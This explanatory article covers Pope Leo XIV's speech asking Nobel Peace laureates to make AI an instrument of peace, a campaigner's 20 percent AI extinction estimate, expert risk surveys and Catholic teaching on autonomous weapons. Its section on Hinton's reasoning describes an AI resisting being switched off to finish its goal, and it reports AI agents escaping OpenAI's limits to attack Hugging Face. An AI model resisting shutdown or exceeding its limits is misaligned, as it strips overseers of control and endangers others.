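# Pope Leo XIV's appeal to Nobel laureates to make AI an instrument of peace

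## What happened in Rome, and what did the pope say?

On 2 December 2026 Pope Leo XIV received the participants in the 20th World Summit of Nobel Laureates for Peace at the Vatican and asked them to work to make artificial intelligence (AI) an instrument of peace. The summit brings together people and organisations that have won the Nobel Peace Prize, along with scientists and other guests. It ran in Rome from 2 to 4 December under the title "AI Journey for Peace". AI refers to computer systems that do work that used to take a human mind, such as writing, recognising images and planning.

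In *Partecipanti al Summit dei Premi Nobel per la Pace* (2026), the Vatican's Italian text of the speech, Leo XIV makes his request in four paragraphs totaling about 320 words. Leo, elected in May 2025, is the first pope from the United States. He leads more than a billion Catholics and heads the Holy See, the Catholic Church's central government. The Holy See conducts diplomacy with states, so his statements about peace reach foreign ministries as well as parishes.

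### The summit and the people who attend it

Mikhail Gorbachev, the last leader of the Soviet Union and winner of the 1990 peace prize, began the summits as a forum where laureates could work on world problems together. Wikipedia's *World Summit of Nobel Peace Laureates* dates his initiative to the 1990s. The organisers count their editions from 1999 in World Summit of Nobel Laureates for Peace's *Speakers* (2026), a page on the Rome meeting's website. With twenty editions in the twenty-eight calendar years from 1999 to 2026, at least eight years had no summit, although Wikipedia and the Spanish-language Catholic news site InfoVaticana, in *El Papa pide a los Premios Nobel de la Paz* (2026), describe it as yearly.

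An independent non-profit body called the Permanent Secretariat runs the event, not the Church. It is based in Piacenza, in northern Italy, and staffed mostly by volunteers. Its president is Ekaterina Zagladina. Its recognised status with the United Nations Economic and Social Council lets it follow the council's work and submit statements.

Organisations attend as laureates because the Nobel committee can give the peace prize to institutions as well as people. The Red Cross has won it three times. An organisation's representative at a summit may have been born long after it won. Joseph Gerson, for example, who spoke to the press before the Rome meeting, is co-president of the International Peace Bureau, which won in 1910. A "Nobel laureate" in a headline may therefore be either a person who won the prize or a current official of an organisation that won it a century ago.

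Three of the individual winners have also been heads of state. José Ramos-Horta, the president of Timor-Leste and the summit's honorary chair, won in 1996 for his part in seeking a peaceful end to the conflict over his country. Óscar Arias, a former president of Costa Rica, won in 1987 for his plan to end the wars in Central America. Lech Wałęsa, who led the Solidarity trade union against Poland's communist government and later became president, won in 1983. The official programme listed all three, according to *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates*, an OSV News story in Catholic Standard. Accounts of the meetings also mention Ramos-Horta and Arias. Wałęsa does not appear in the pope's greeting or among the reported speakers at the Italian president's reception, so his role is less clear.

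The organisers' website has a separate category for Nobel laureates in science, and a longer list of moderators and speakers who have no Nobel Prize at all. A month before the event that list included:

- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI;
- Mariarosaria Taddeo, who teaches digital ethics and defence technologies at Oxford;
- Kate Crawford, the author of *Atlas of AI*;
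- Renée DiResta of Georgetown University, the author of *Invisible Rulers*;
- José Manuel Barroso, a former president of the European Commission.

The website listed these people as expected participants, and their entries were still changing, so the list is better evidence of what the organisers wanted to discuss than of who took part. The organisers had evidently looked for people who study AI, including its military uses, rather than relying only on the laureates' moral standing.

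AI is a new main subject for the summit, which has usually focused on older dangers. The summit had met in Rome before, in December 2014, for its 14th edition. The NEWS's *Nobel peace winners fear growing global conflict* (2014) reported the laureates' concern about nuclear war and "a new and more dangerous Cold War". Nuclear threats were still a subject in 2026, along with the climate crisis and the risks of AI, according to OSV News.

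The December summit is easy to confuse with another meeting held in Rome earlier that year. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War met at Castel Gandolfo and in Rome on 14–16 July 2026 and ended with the Rome Declaration. *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration* (Taboada and Torres Fonseca, 2026) reported more than 30 Nobel laureates at the assembly's close in Rome's city hall, but called the meeting the "World Summit of Nobel Peace Laureates", the older name of the December event. The December summit produced a separate declaration.

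### From the press conference to the close

The public statements began on 1 December, the day before the summit, when Gerson named three immediate threats to human existence at a press conference: nuclear weapons, climate change and AI. He warned of "disasters of enormous proportions" and cited an estimate of up to a 20 percent risk that AI could destroy humanity. His words appear a few paragraphs below the pope's in the OSV News story, and a hasty reader could mistake them for the pope's.

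Warnings on that scale mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Gerson's central concern, however, was military, and that debate uses its own terms. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. Nuclear command and control is the people, sensors, computers and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to decide on and order the use of nuclear weapons. AI can be part of nuclear command and control even if no autonomous weapon is involved. For example, a program that sorts radar signals can change what an officer believes about an incoming missile.

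The summit opened on Wednesday 2 December. Lanzara (2026), in *Ai*, had reported for the Italian news agency Adnkronos the week before that the venue would be the Auditorium della Conciliazione, a concert hall on the avenue that leads to St Peter's Square. Leo received the participants on the opening day in the nearby Clementine Hall, in the Apostolic Palace. Adibuah (2026), in *Papa Leão XIV alerta ganhadores do Nobel sobre risco da inteligência artificial*, reported that more than twenty laureates met him.

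The first day's sessions began with an artistic opening, and Arias was among the speakers. Zazoom's *Arte e valori al Summit mondiale dei Premi Nobel* (2026), which relays a report by the Holy See's news service, highlights two words that recurred in the debates. One was the English word "agency", the capacity to decide and act for oneself, and the other was "algoretica", an Italian coinage for an ethics that engineers build into algorithms from the start.

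Italian President Sergio Mattarella took up that question on 3 December, when he received a delegation of the laureates at the Quirinale, his official residence. Zagladina introduced the meeting. According to Byoblu's *Mattarella sull'IA ai Nobel per la Pace al Quirinale* (2026), the speakers included Ramos-Horta, Arias, the Catholic archbishop Vincenzo Paglia and Giorgio Parisi, an Italian physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 2021.

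Mattarella covered more political ground than the pope had the day before. He called AI a revolution of unprecedented speed and doubted whether national and international legal systems could govern it. He said the choice of how to use it belongs to everyone and to public institutions, and becomes more delicate in areas of crisis and in armed conflict. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Mattarella*, the first of two dispatches, he also said that technological and economic power has gathered in the hands of a few private actors, whose influence now extends to the balance between states. He described AI as new ground for competition among states, which feeds inequality, and asked the international community for "common rules".

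The other dispatch, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Mattarella*, published a few minutes later, includes the remark that Italian headlines took up. Mattarella said that, faced with the temptation to delegate decisions to machines, people need to rediscover the value of their own choices and the courage to take responsibility for them. He also said that meeting and dialogue can lead to effective arms control, especially of nuclear weapons. Sky TG24's *IA, Mattarella* (2026) reported that he also cited the pope's warning about the risks of AI without adequate governance, which comes from *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo's encyclical of May 2026. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter, among the weightiest documents a pope issues.

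As Italy's president, Mattarella represents the state and guards its constitution but does not set government policy, so his call did not commit Italy to any treaty or law. Still, it shows that a speaker at the same summit, before many of the same people, could openly mention private power and ask for rules without disrupting the tone of the occasion.

The summit closed on 4 December, when the Nobel Peace laureates had their final declaration, with its requests to governments, read out.

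### The speech, paragraph by paragraph

Leo spoke in English, as InfoVaticana notes from the Holy See's press bulletin. So the English sentences that news outlets quoted are probably closer to what the laureates heard than the Italian version, which differs at a few points.

Leo began with a short blessing and a "good morning". In the first paragraph, he welcomed the participants, named the summit's theme, and greeted Cardinal Óscar Rodríguez Maradiaga, from Honduras, and Ramos-Horta by name. He thanked the others as a group for their dedication to peace.

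In the second paragraph, Leo took a sentence from the address that John Paul II, pope from 1978 to 2005, gave to the second summit on 13 November 2000, a year after the first. As translated in Catholic Culture's *Pope encourages Nobel laureates to work for peace in AI era*, John Paul asked his audience to make sure that "new generations" turn away from "discrimination, exclusion and conflict" and take the path to peace. The sentence is about young people and does not mention machines or weapons.

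Leo told his guests that their work over the years had given that appeal concrete form. He said their experience showed that the human capacity for reconciliation stays alive even amid violence, injustice and despair. If reconciliation is a human capacity, a machine may help or hinder people in using it, but it cannot reconcile with an enemy on their behalf. Leo did not draw that conclusion himself, but Mattarella came close to it the next day, when he said that no innovation could replace listening, solidarity and the meeting of persons.

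Leo made his request in the third paragraph, where he said that the appeal to work for peace now "takes on a new dimension", because the challenges of AI call the laureates to extend their commitment to "the responsible development and use of this technology". In the Italian text, the adjective "responsible" is singular and stands with "use", so a strict reader could apply it to use alone, though in English it covers development too.

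The difference in wording is small, but it matters to a familiar dispute about technology. Some people hold that a tool is neutral and that only its users can do wrong with it. Critics answer that designers settle a good deal in advance, including what a system optimises, whose data it learns from and what it will refuse to do. A peace movement concerned only with use would address soldiers and ministers, but one that also considers development has to address engineers and the companies that employ them, whom peace laureates have not usually had to persuade. The English wording covers both groups, and even the Italian mentions development.

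Leo then quoted paragraph 100 of his own *Magnifica humanitas*, which describes AI, in the Italian, as "un aiuto prezioso che richiede attenzione", a valuable aid that requires attention. InfoVaticana's Spanish account of the speech gives the phrase as a valuable tool that demands vigilance. "Vigilance" suggests a threat to watch for, while "attention" suggests ordinary care. Both versions put the praise before the caution, and neither is hostile to the technology.

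Leo then said, in the sentence that most reports quoted, that the laureates' expertise and efforts can help technological progress to serve human dignity and fraternity "rather than becoming an instrument of division, domination, or violence". Of these three harms, only violence is plainly a matter of war. Leo gave no examples, so we can only guess at his meaning, but division could include propaganda and the sorting of people into hostile camps, and domination could include the hold of a state over its citizens, or of a rich company or country over a poor one. The theme was current at the Vatican. InfoVaticana notes that Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Holy See's secretary of state, had spoken at a Roman university only days earlier about defending human dignity against AI and a "logic of domination".

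Leo ended the paragraph by encouraging the laureates to keep looking for an "unarmed and disarming" peace, his phrase for a peace that does not rest on weapons or fear and leads others to disarm. He had used the phrase in his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, and he used it again in late November before more than 250 heads of religious orders. In this sentence he asked the laureates to continue their "reflections", but he did not suggest a campaign.

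The headlines came from the fourth paragraph, the closing appeal. Leo urged the laureates to continue their efforts as bravely and firmly as before, so that AI "may become an instrument of peace" and people not yet born can inherit the "grandeur of humanity" intact. He finished by asking God to bless them and their families with wisdom and strength.

Leo used the word "instrument" first with division, domination and violence, and then with peace. The word would also remind many Catholics of the opening of a popular prayer, traditionally linked to Francis of Assisi, in which the speaker asks God to make him an instrument of peace. Leo did not mention the prayer, and he applied the word to a technology with people in charge of it rather than to a person.

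"Grandeur of humanity" also echoes the title of the encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, Latin for "magnificent humanity". The echo is closer in the Italian text, which has "magnificenza dell'umanità", though Leo was speaking English and the Italian wording may owe something to a translator. The verb supports the link in both languages, since the encyclical is about safeguarding the human person in the age of AI and Leo hoped to see humanity's grandeur "safeguarded". Grandeur concerns what human beings are worth, so people could lose much of it even if everyone survived. Gerson had spoken the day before about whether they would survive. The phrase "generations to come" returns to John Paul's "new generations", roughly where the speech's argument began.

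### What Leo left out

Leo did not estimate the probability of catastrophe. He named no company, and the only state he named was Timor-Leste, as part of Ramos-Horta's title. He proposed no law, treaty, ban or pause, and gave the laureates no task that could later be checked. The Italian text does not contain the words "war", "weapon" or "nuclear". Its closest reference to arms is the phrase "unarmed and disarming".

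The speech's lack of detail is weak evidence of indifference. Popes receive visiting groups constantly, and usually give them a page of welcome and encouragement, leaving doctrine to longer documents. Leo referred to two of his own, the encyclical and the peace message, which explain his reasons. A detailed legislative programme would also have been out of place because most laureates don't command armies or sit in parliament.

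The omissions limit what others can fairly report that he said on 2 December. In Adibuah's headline, for example, the pope warns Nobel winners about the risk of artificial intelligence. The Italian text does contain a caution, in the clause about division, domination and violence and in the remark that AI requires attention, but Leo spoke of "challenges" and did not use the word "risk".

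## Who gave the 20 percent estimate, and what does it rest on?

Joseph Gerson cited the 20 percent figure as other people's estimate at the press conference on 1 December, the day before Pope Leo spoke. Leo's speech to the laureates contains neither the figure nor the phrase "disasters of enormous proportions".

The fullest account of Gerson's remarks is El Pregonero's *Una humanidad que hay que salvar* (2026), a Spanish text by the Holy See's news service. Gerson spoke after Shirin Ebadi, the Iranian lawyer who won the peace prize in 2003, described some of the current wars. He said that a growing number of business leaders and AI scientists rightly warn of such disasters if strict controls are missing, and he attributed the 20 percent figure to some of them. By saying "rightly", Gerson endorsed the warning, but not necessarily the percentage. He did not name the experts or give a year.

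The famous phrase comes from OSV News, which credits the Vatican's news service with contributing to its story. The Spanish version has "catástrofes de dimensiones colosales", or catastrophes of colossal dimensions. The percentage is the same in both, but at least one is a translation, so the exact adjective is weak evidence of the original wording.

Gerson also said that unrestrained competition between the great powers is pushing humanity towards the abyss, and that small states or armed groups could cause catastrophes with AI. He did not think any of this was inevitable. He praised *Magnifica humanitas* and hoped the summit's final declaration would become a powerful new call to action.

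### How the figure came to look like the pope's

OSV News covered both men in one story, under a headline about Leo and a photograph of him. Leo's words fill the opening paragraphs. Gerson first appears about halfway down, under a subheading about former heads of state, so a skimming reader could miss the change of speaker. A few lines after the percentage, Gerson calls the pope's encyclical a valuable "warning", which puts Leo's name close to the idea of a warning.

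The page's description, the short summary a website supplies for search engines to show beneath a headline, is more misleading than its text. OSV News filled it with Gerson's two phrases, about disasters and the 20 percent risk, and named no speaker. Anyone who saw only the headline and the description would naturally conclude that Leo had said both. Catholic Standard reprinted the story the next day without its subheadings, so the text goes from the list of laureates to Gerson without a break.

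Both versions attribute every quotation correctly in the body of the story. Attributing the estimate to the pope would still matter, because he would be using the authority of his office to support an empirical claim about human extinction, on which the Church has no special knowledge. Critics could fairly ask him where he got the number. Gerson is a peace campaigner quoting experts, so the experts would have to explain it.

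### Whose estimate Gerson was citing

The most likely source is Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) gives his estimate as a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. "Up to 20 percent" leaves off the lower end of that range. The link to Hinton is an inference, since Gerson named nobody and other well-known people have used the same number.

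An extinction-risk estimate, often called "p(doom)" in the field, is a person's stated probability that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity. Hinton gave his on BBC Radio 4 in December 2024, covering the next thirty years, and repeated it through 2026 with heavy qualifications. In August 2026 he told CNN that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). On 9 September he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10 percent seemed not unreasonable, that 1 percent would be silly, and that nobody knows how to work it out. ifeng's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Business Insider's account of the interview, adds that Hinton used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years off, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less.

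Other leaders of the industry have given figures too, and few of them were talking about quite the same thing.

| Who | Occasion | Outcome described | Time span | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | BBC Radio 4, December 2024 | human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | Joe Rogan's podcast, February 2025 | "annihilation" | none given | 20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Axios event in Washington, September 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | none given | 25% |
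| An Anthropic safety researcher | public statement, September 2026 | AI "could kill all humans" | 10 years | over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | BBC *Newsnight*, September 2026 | everyone dies | about 10 years | about 10% |

Reports also disagree about who gave the Anthropic estimate. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* credits it to a senior researcher at the company, who spoke after a colleague had resigned over similar fears. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* also separates the researcher from the departing employee, who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". ifeng attributes both statements to Jacob Coxon, who did resign. The two English-language outlets are probably right. Readers could confuse Leo and Gerson in much the same way, by crediting the more striking number to whichever speaker they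 remember.

Gerson's claim that more and more insiders are worried is easier to support than any percentage. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the Anthropic warnings came days after OpenAI leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, had described AI as entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase. By then the subject had become ordinary news, and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), an explainer on p(doom) for general readers, appeared the same day.

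Hinton's estimate rests on an argument rather than a measurement. Ma (2026) sets out the main step in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*: when people give an AI system a goal, it works out smaller goals that help it get there. Some of those could set it against people even if nobody intended harm. For example, a system that can't finish its task if someone switches it off has a reason to prevent that. If it is also much more capable than the people in charge of it, they may not be able to correct it. Hinton has mentioned cyberattacks and engineered viruses as ways a catastrophe could then unfold.

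There is some evidence for the early steps. Constantin reports that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped OpenAI's limits and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton pointed out that only a few years earlier, people had dismissed the idea of rogue agents learning to talk to each other as science fiction. An incident like the Hugging Face attack makes loss of control less speculative, but we can't tell from it whether the chance of the final step is 2 percent or 20 percent.

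The 20 percent estimate Gerson used is also a poor measure of the danger he put first, which is that nuclear powers are raising the risk of a fatal miscalculation by building AI into their armed forces. Hinton's reasoning is mostly about machines that escape human control. But a nuclear war could begin simply because an officer trusted a faulty program, and it might leave many survivors.

### What larger groups of experts have answered

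A few famous people's views can't show what a whole field thinks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey on that question. In late 2023, the team wrote to researchers who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences, and 2,778 of them replied, roughly one in seven. Some respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" within the next 100 years. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 14.4 percent.

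The same set of answers can give both numbers. Suppose ten researchers reply 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent. The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, so it is 5. The mean is the total, 144, divided by ten, or 14.4. The two highest answers make up 100 of that 144. If the highest were 100 instead of 60, the mean would rise to 18.4 and the median would still be 5.

The median describes a typical researcher, but the mean is the better guide for a minister who doesn't know which of the ten to trust and so weighs them equally, because a one-in-ten chance that the most worried person is right is worth taking seriously. Campaigners tend to quote the mean and sceptics the median, and both quote correctly. In the invented list, four people in ten put the risk at 10 percent or more. In the real survey, the share was between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording,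 so a figure like Hinton's was well within the normal range of opinion among the researchers who answered.

People who specialise in forecasting have given much lower figures. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, held between June and October 2022. It brought together 80 experts on various dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting political and economic events. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent, and the AI experts' was 3 percent. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

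The institute tried again with a smaller group, choosing people because they disagreed. The participants read the same material and talked for weeks. In results released in 2024, the worried side put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical side, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent.

The tournament ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Grace's respondents answered before AI agents were of much use. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament's short-term forecasts with the outcomes and found that both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6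 percent.

That result should lower confidence in the 0.38 percent estimate, though it is hard to say by how much. A forecaster can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right that people will manage the technology. The institute found no clear link between how accurate participants were on the short-term questions and how much they feared extinction. It would therefore be a mistake to simply raise the old risk figures in proportion to the errors in the benchmark forecasts.

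For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Of these, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. This idea is the core of Hinton's argument, so many of the experts had apparently formed a view of the risk without knowing the main case for it. Some might still find that case unconvincing if they knew it.

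The 2026 figures come from individuals who chose to speak, among them Hinton and the Anthropic researcher. They show that some people close to the most capable systems are no less worried than they were in 2023, but learning what the median researcher now thinks would require a new survey.

### Why the figures are so far apart

Much of the spread has causes other than disagreement about AI, one being that the estimates cover different outcomes. Extinction means that everyone dies, while disempowerment could leave billions alive with no say over their future. Grace's question combined the two, so its answers should be higher than answers about extinction alone. The tournament's organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived, and asked separately about a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. The superforecasters' median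 was 0.38 percent for extinction caused by AI and 2.1 percent for a catastrophe caused by AI. The experts' medians were 3 and 12 percent.

Reporters add to the confusion about Hinton's 10 to 20 percent estimate. Constantin describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity, while Scribner calls it the chance of "societal collapse". People can survive the collapse of their society, as they did when the Roman Empire fell.

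The time period matters just as much, because a percentage means little without one. If the risk is 10 percent per decade, the total is 27 percent after thirty years, since 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.73, and more than half by 2100. A 20 percent risk spread evenly over thirty years is only about 7 percent per decade. Hinton's estimate has hardly changed since 2024, but he now thinks the danger may come within ten years, so the annual risk it implies has risen considerably. The even spread is only for illustration. Hinton probably doesn't assume it, since he expects the critical moment to come when machines overtake people.

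The estimates also depend on who is asked. Researchers who think about catastrophe may be more likely to answer a survey about the future of AI, and six in seven of the researchers Grace's team contacted did not reply. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, where predicting little change is usually right. Company leaders have a reason to give high estimates, because a frightening product sounds powerful, and a reason to give low ones, because a frightening industry attracts regulators.

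The wording of the question also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" and others about the same outcome from human inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could end badly, so the second probability can't logically be higher than the first. Yet the median was 5 percent for the broad question and 10 percent for the narrow one. Naming a way for the disaster to happen seems to have made it easier to picture. The difference between the two medians is as large as many of the disagreements the survey was meant to measure.

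Karger's team found an even bigger effect among the general public. People asked for the chance of human extinction this century as a percentage typically said about 5 percent. Another group first saw examples of rare events, such as a lightning strike, and answered in the form "one in so many", typically giving around one in 15 million. Someone who thinks an event very unlikely may write 1 or 5 when asked for a percentage simply because these look like small numbers.

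### Estimates with no track record

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly attacked Hinton's figure in September 2026. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he told Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* podcaster. He called the figures hurtful and said they could frighten young people out of going to college. Huang's company sells the chips that most advanced AI runs on, which is a reason to check his argument but not to ignore it.

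A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which they give a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten. Weather forecasters can test their calibration every day. Forecasts of human extinction can't be tested this way, because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to check the forecast. There are also no past cases of a species building machines smarter than itself from which to calculate a base rate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argued in a 2024 essay that this makes such probabilities too unreliable to guide policy. They also pointed out that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't help much. A forecaster who says 1 percent when the true probability is one in 10,000 will look almost perfect over a hundred such questions, because very likely none of the events will happen, even though the estimate is a hundred times too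 high.

Hinton concedes most of this when he speaks of a wild guess, but he argues that people have to act anyway. According to Constantin, he told the *Guardian* in October that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a one-in-ten chance of crashing. A government that leaves AI development alone because the risk is unknown acts as if the risk were close to zero, and it has no better evidence for that estimate than Hinton has for 10 percent.

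The bus comparison makes refusing look too easy, though. A passenger who refuses to board can catch another bus in twenty minutes, but slowing or stopping AI could delay medicines and other things that people badly need. A country that stops building AI also remains exposed to what the others build. The analogy supports taking a rough estimate seriously, but Huang's complaint has more force on the question of how much to give up because of that estimate, since the answer would differ between 1 percent and 10 percent.

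### Would the case for safeguards hold at 2 percent?

A risk of 2 percent, a tenth of the figure Gerson cited, is not an extreme assumption, because it lies between the superforecasters' median and that of Grace's researchers. If the outcome is the death of everyone, a 2 percent chance of losing about eight billion people means 160 million expected deaths, more than most estimates of the deaths in the two world wars combined.

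A safeguard is worth having if the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost. One that removes a tenth of the risk would save an average of 160 million lives if the risk is 20 percent, 16 million if it is 2 percent, and about three million if it is the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. Outside testing of powerful models, or a rule that companies must report dangerous failures, would cost very little compared with the value of saving even three million lives.

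A 2 percent risk over ten years is about one in 500 per year. Other industries have far stricter limits. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below about one in 10,000 per year, and most such accidents would kill few people or none.

This kind of arithmetic can seem to justify almost any expense to prevent almost any invented danger, as long as the danger threatens all eight billion people. The AI case has more support than that, because experts can examine the proposed mechanism and some early incidents fit it. The argument is weakest on how much of the risk a given safeguard removes. Nobody has measured that either, and a badly designed rule could remove none of it. The argument therefore supports only safeguards that have a plausible way of working.

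The size of the estimate matters much more for drastic measures. A long worldwide halt to frontier AI would give up large benefits, perhaps including many lives saved. Someone could reasonably accept that loss if the estimate were 20 percent but not if it were 2 percent. Gerson asked for "serious safeguards and control mechanisms", a more modest demand that would still be reasonable at 2 percent.

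His wording also helps his case. He spoke of what AI could do *without* such controls, whereas Grace's respondents estimated the overall risk, and many of them presumably assumed that people would take some precautions. The overall risk could be 2 percent even if the risk without precautions were much higher. Some respondents may even have given low estimates because they expected warnings like Gerson's to work.

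The smaller number is a bigger problem for Gerson's ranking of the dangers, which put AI beside nuclear weapons as an immediate existential threat. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4 percent, about twice their figure for AI. The experts rated AI the greater risk, at 12 percent compared with 8 percent for nuclear weapons. The order hardly matters for Gerson's main worry, the use of AI by nuclear powers, because in that case the two dangers are the same.

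## What does the Catholic Church teach about AI and war?

The Catholic Church teaches that a human being must make any decision to kill in war and must answer for it. It accepts that a state may defend itself by force, but popes have been narrowing that permission for about sixty years, and Leo XIV narrowed it further in *Magnifica humanitas*. His December speech to the laureates relied on this teaching without setting it out.

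### The older rules on war

In the fifth century, Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa, gave the Church its first framework for judging wars, according to Aleteia's *The Pope says just war theory is over* (2026). The "just war" theory that grew out of it covers when a state may go to war and how its soldiers must behave while fighting.

The modern conditions for going to war are in no. 2309 of the Holy See's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the official summary of Catholic belief. A state may defend itself by military force only if all of these hold at once:

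- the damage the aggressor does is lasting, grave and certain;
- every other way of ending it has proved impractical or ineffective;
- there are serious prospects of success;
- the use of arms will not cause worse evils than the one it removes.

The last condition is proportionality, and the power of modern weapons counts heavily in judging it. That judgment belongs to those responsible for the common good, which in practice means governments. This is a weakness, because a government that wants a war assesses whether its own war is justified.

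Once a war has begun, soldiers must observe distinction, the separation of people who are fighting from people who are not. No. 2313 requires humane treatment of non-combatants, wounded soldiers and prisoners, and no. 2314 condemns the indiscriminate destruction of whole cities as a crime against God and man. Proportionality also applies to individual attacks, as it does in the laws of war. Even an attack on a lawful target is wrong if the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. For example, a commander may attack a sniper on a roof, but may not do so by destroying the building with forty families inside.

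Under No. 2313 of the Catechism, soldiers also cannot use blind obedience as an excuse for carrying out criminal orders, and they must resist an order to commit genocide. The rule was hardly written with robots in mind, but it depends on criminal orders having to pass through people who can refuse them. A commander with ten thousand autonomous weapons would need the cooperation of far fewer people than one with ten thousand soldiers.

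### Francis on choosing and deciding

Francis, Leo's predecessor, applied this tradition to AI in June 2024, when he became the first pope to address a summit of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. His argument, in the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), rests on the difference between choosing and deciding. A machine can make a technical choice among possibilities using fixed criteria or statistical inference, but a person can also decide, which means weighing values, duties and the consequences for other people. Francis linked this ability to *phronesis*, or practical wisdom in Greek philosophy. Since machines lack it, he said, decisions must stay with people. He asked the leaders to reconsider lethal autonomous weapons and ultimately ban their use, saying, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human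 being."

Taken literally, that sentence does not cover all military automation. A system that automatically shoots down incoming rockets does not choose to kill anyone, so it seems to fall outside the rule, though this is less clear if it mistakes an airliner for a rocket.

Francis's most useful example was software that some judges use to help decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. It uses categories such as the type of offence, behaviour in prison, ethnic origin and credit rating to predict whether the prisoner will offend again. Francis objected that these categories may carry prejudices, and that a machine cannot take into account that people develop and can surprise us. He didn't extend the example to war, but a program that estimates from phone records and movements whether a man is a fighter makes a similar kind of prediction, and that man, unlike the prisoner, cannot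 appeal.

He was less consistent on whether technology is neutral, the dispute behind Leo's wording about "development and use" in December. Early in the speech he called AI a tool whose benefits and harms depend on how people use it. Later he said that no innovation is neutral, because every technology arranges power among people and reflects its makers' view of the world. He partly reconciled the two claims by calling AI a unique kind of tool, because it can adapt to its task and make choices its user did not make, while a knife stays under its user's control.

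*Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence that two Vatican departments wrote and Francis approved, develops the military argument. It grants in no. 99 that AI's analytical abilities could help nations seek peace. But it warns that remote-controlled weapons have already made killing feel more distant and that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage. A government that risks few of its own soldiers has less reason to exhaust the alternatives, so these weapons work against the condition that war be a last resort. They could also lead to an arms race. No. 100 repeats Francis's call for a ban on the grounds that machines lack the human capacity for moral judgment.

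*Antiqua et Nova* also addresses the risk of extinction. It says in no. 101 that it is a small step from machines that kill precisely to machines capable of large-scale destruction, and that the "existential risk" some AI researchers fear demands serious attention. In no. 102, however, it calls the misuse of AI by malicious people the more immediate and pressing concern. Nearly two years before Joseph Gerson's press conference, the Vatican had therefore addressed the danger he described, though it gave no probability and ranked the danger lower than he did.

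### An unarmed and disarming peace

Leo first used the phrase "unarmed and disarming" from the balcony of St Peter's on the evening of his election, 8 May 2025. He explains it at length in *Peace be with you all* (Leo XIV, 2025), his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026. The Vatican's Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development wrote in its announcement, *Theme of the Message for World Day of Peace 2026*, that a disarming peace can resolve conflicts and create trust between people who had none.

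The idea of an unarmed peace comes from the Gospels, where Jesus tells a follower who tries to defend him to put his sword away. Leo stresses that Jesus waged an unarmed struggle in real historical and political circumstances, and that even his disciples objected. He evidently expects the same objection from modern governments, because he turns next to deterrence, the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to retaliate.

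Leo argues that deterrence, especially nuclear deterrence, builds relations between nations on fear and domination instead of law, justice and trust. Governments then present each rise in military spending as a justified response to someone else's threat. He cites a 9.4 percent increase worldwide in 2024, to $2,718 billion, or 2.5 percent of global output. He also quotes John XXIII, who wrote in 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis, that a nuclear war could start by chance even if nobody would dare to start one deliberately.

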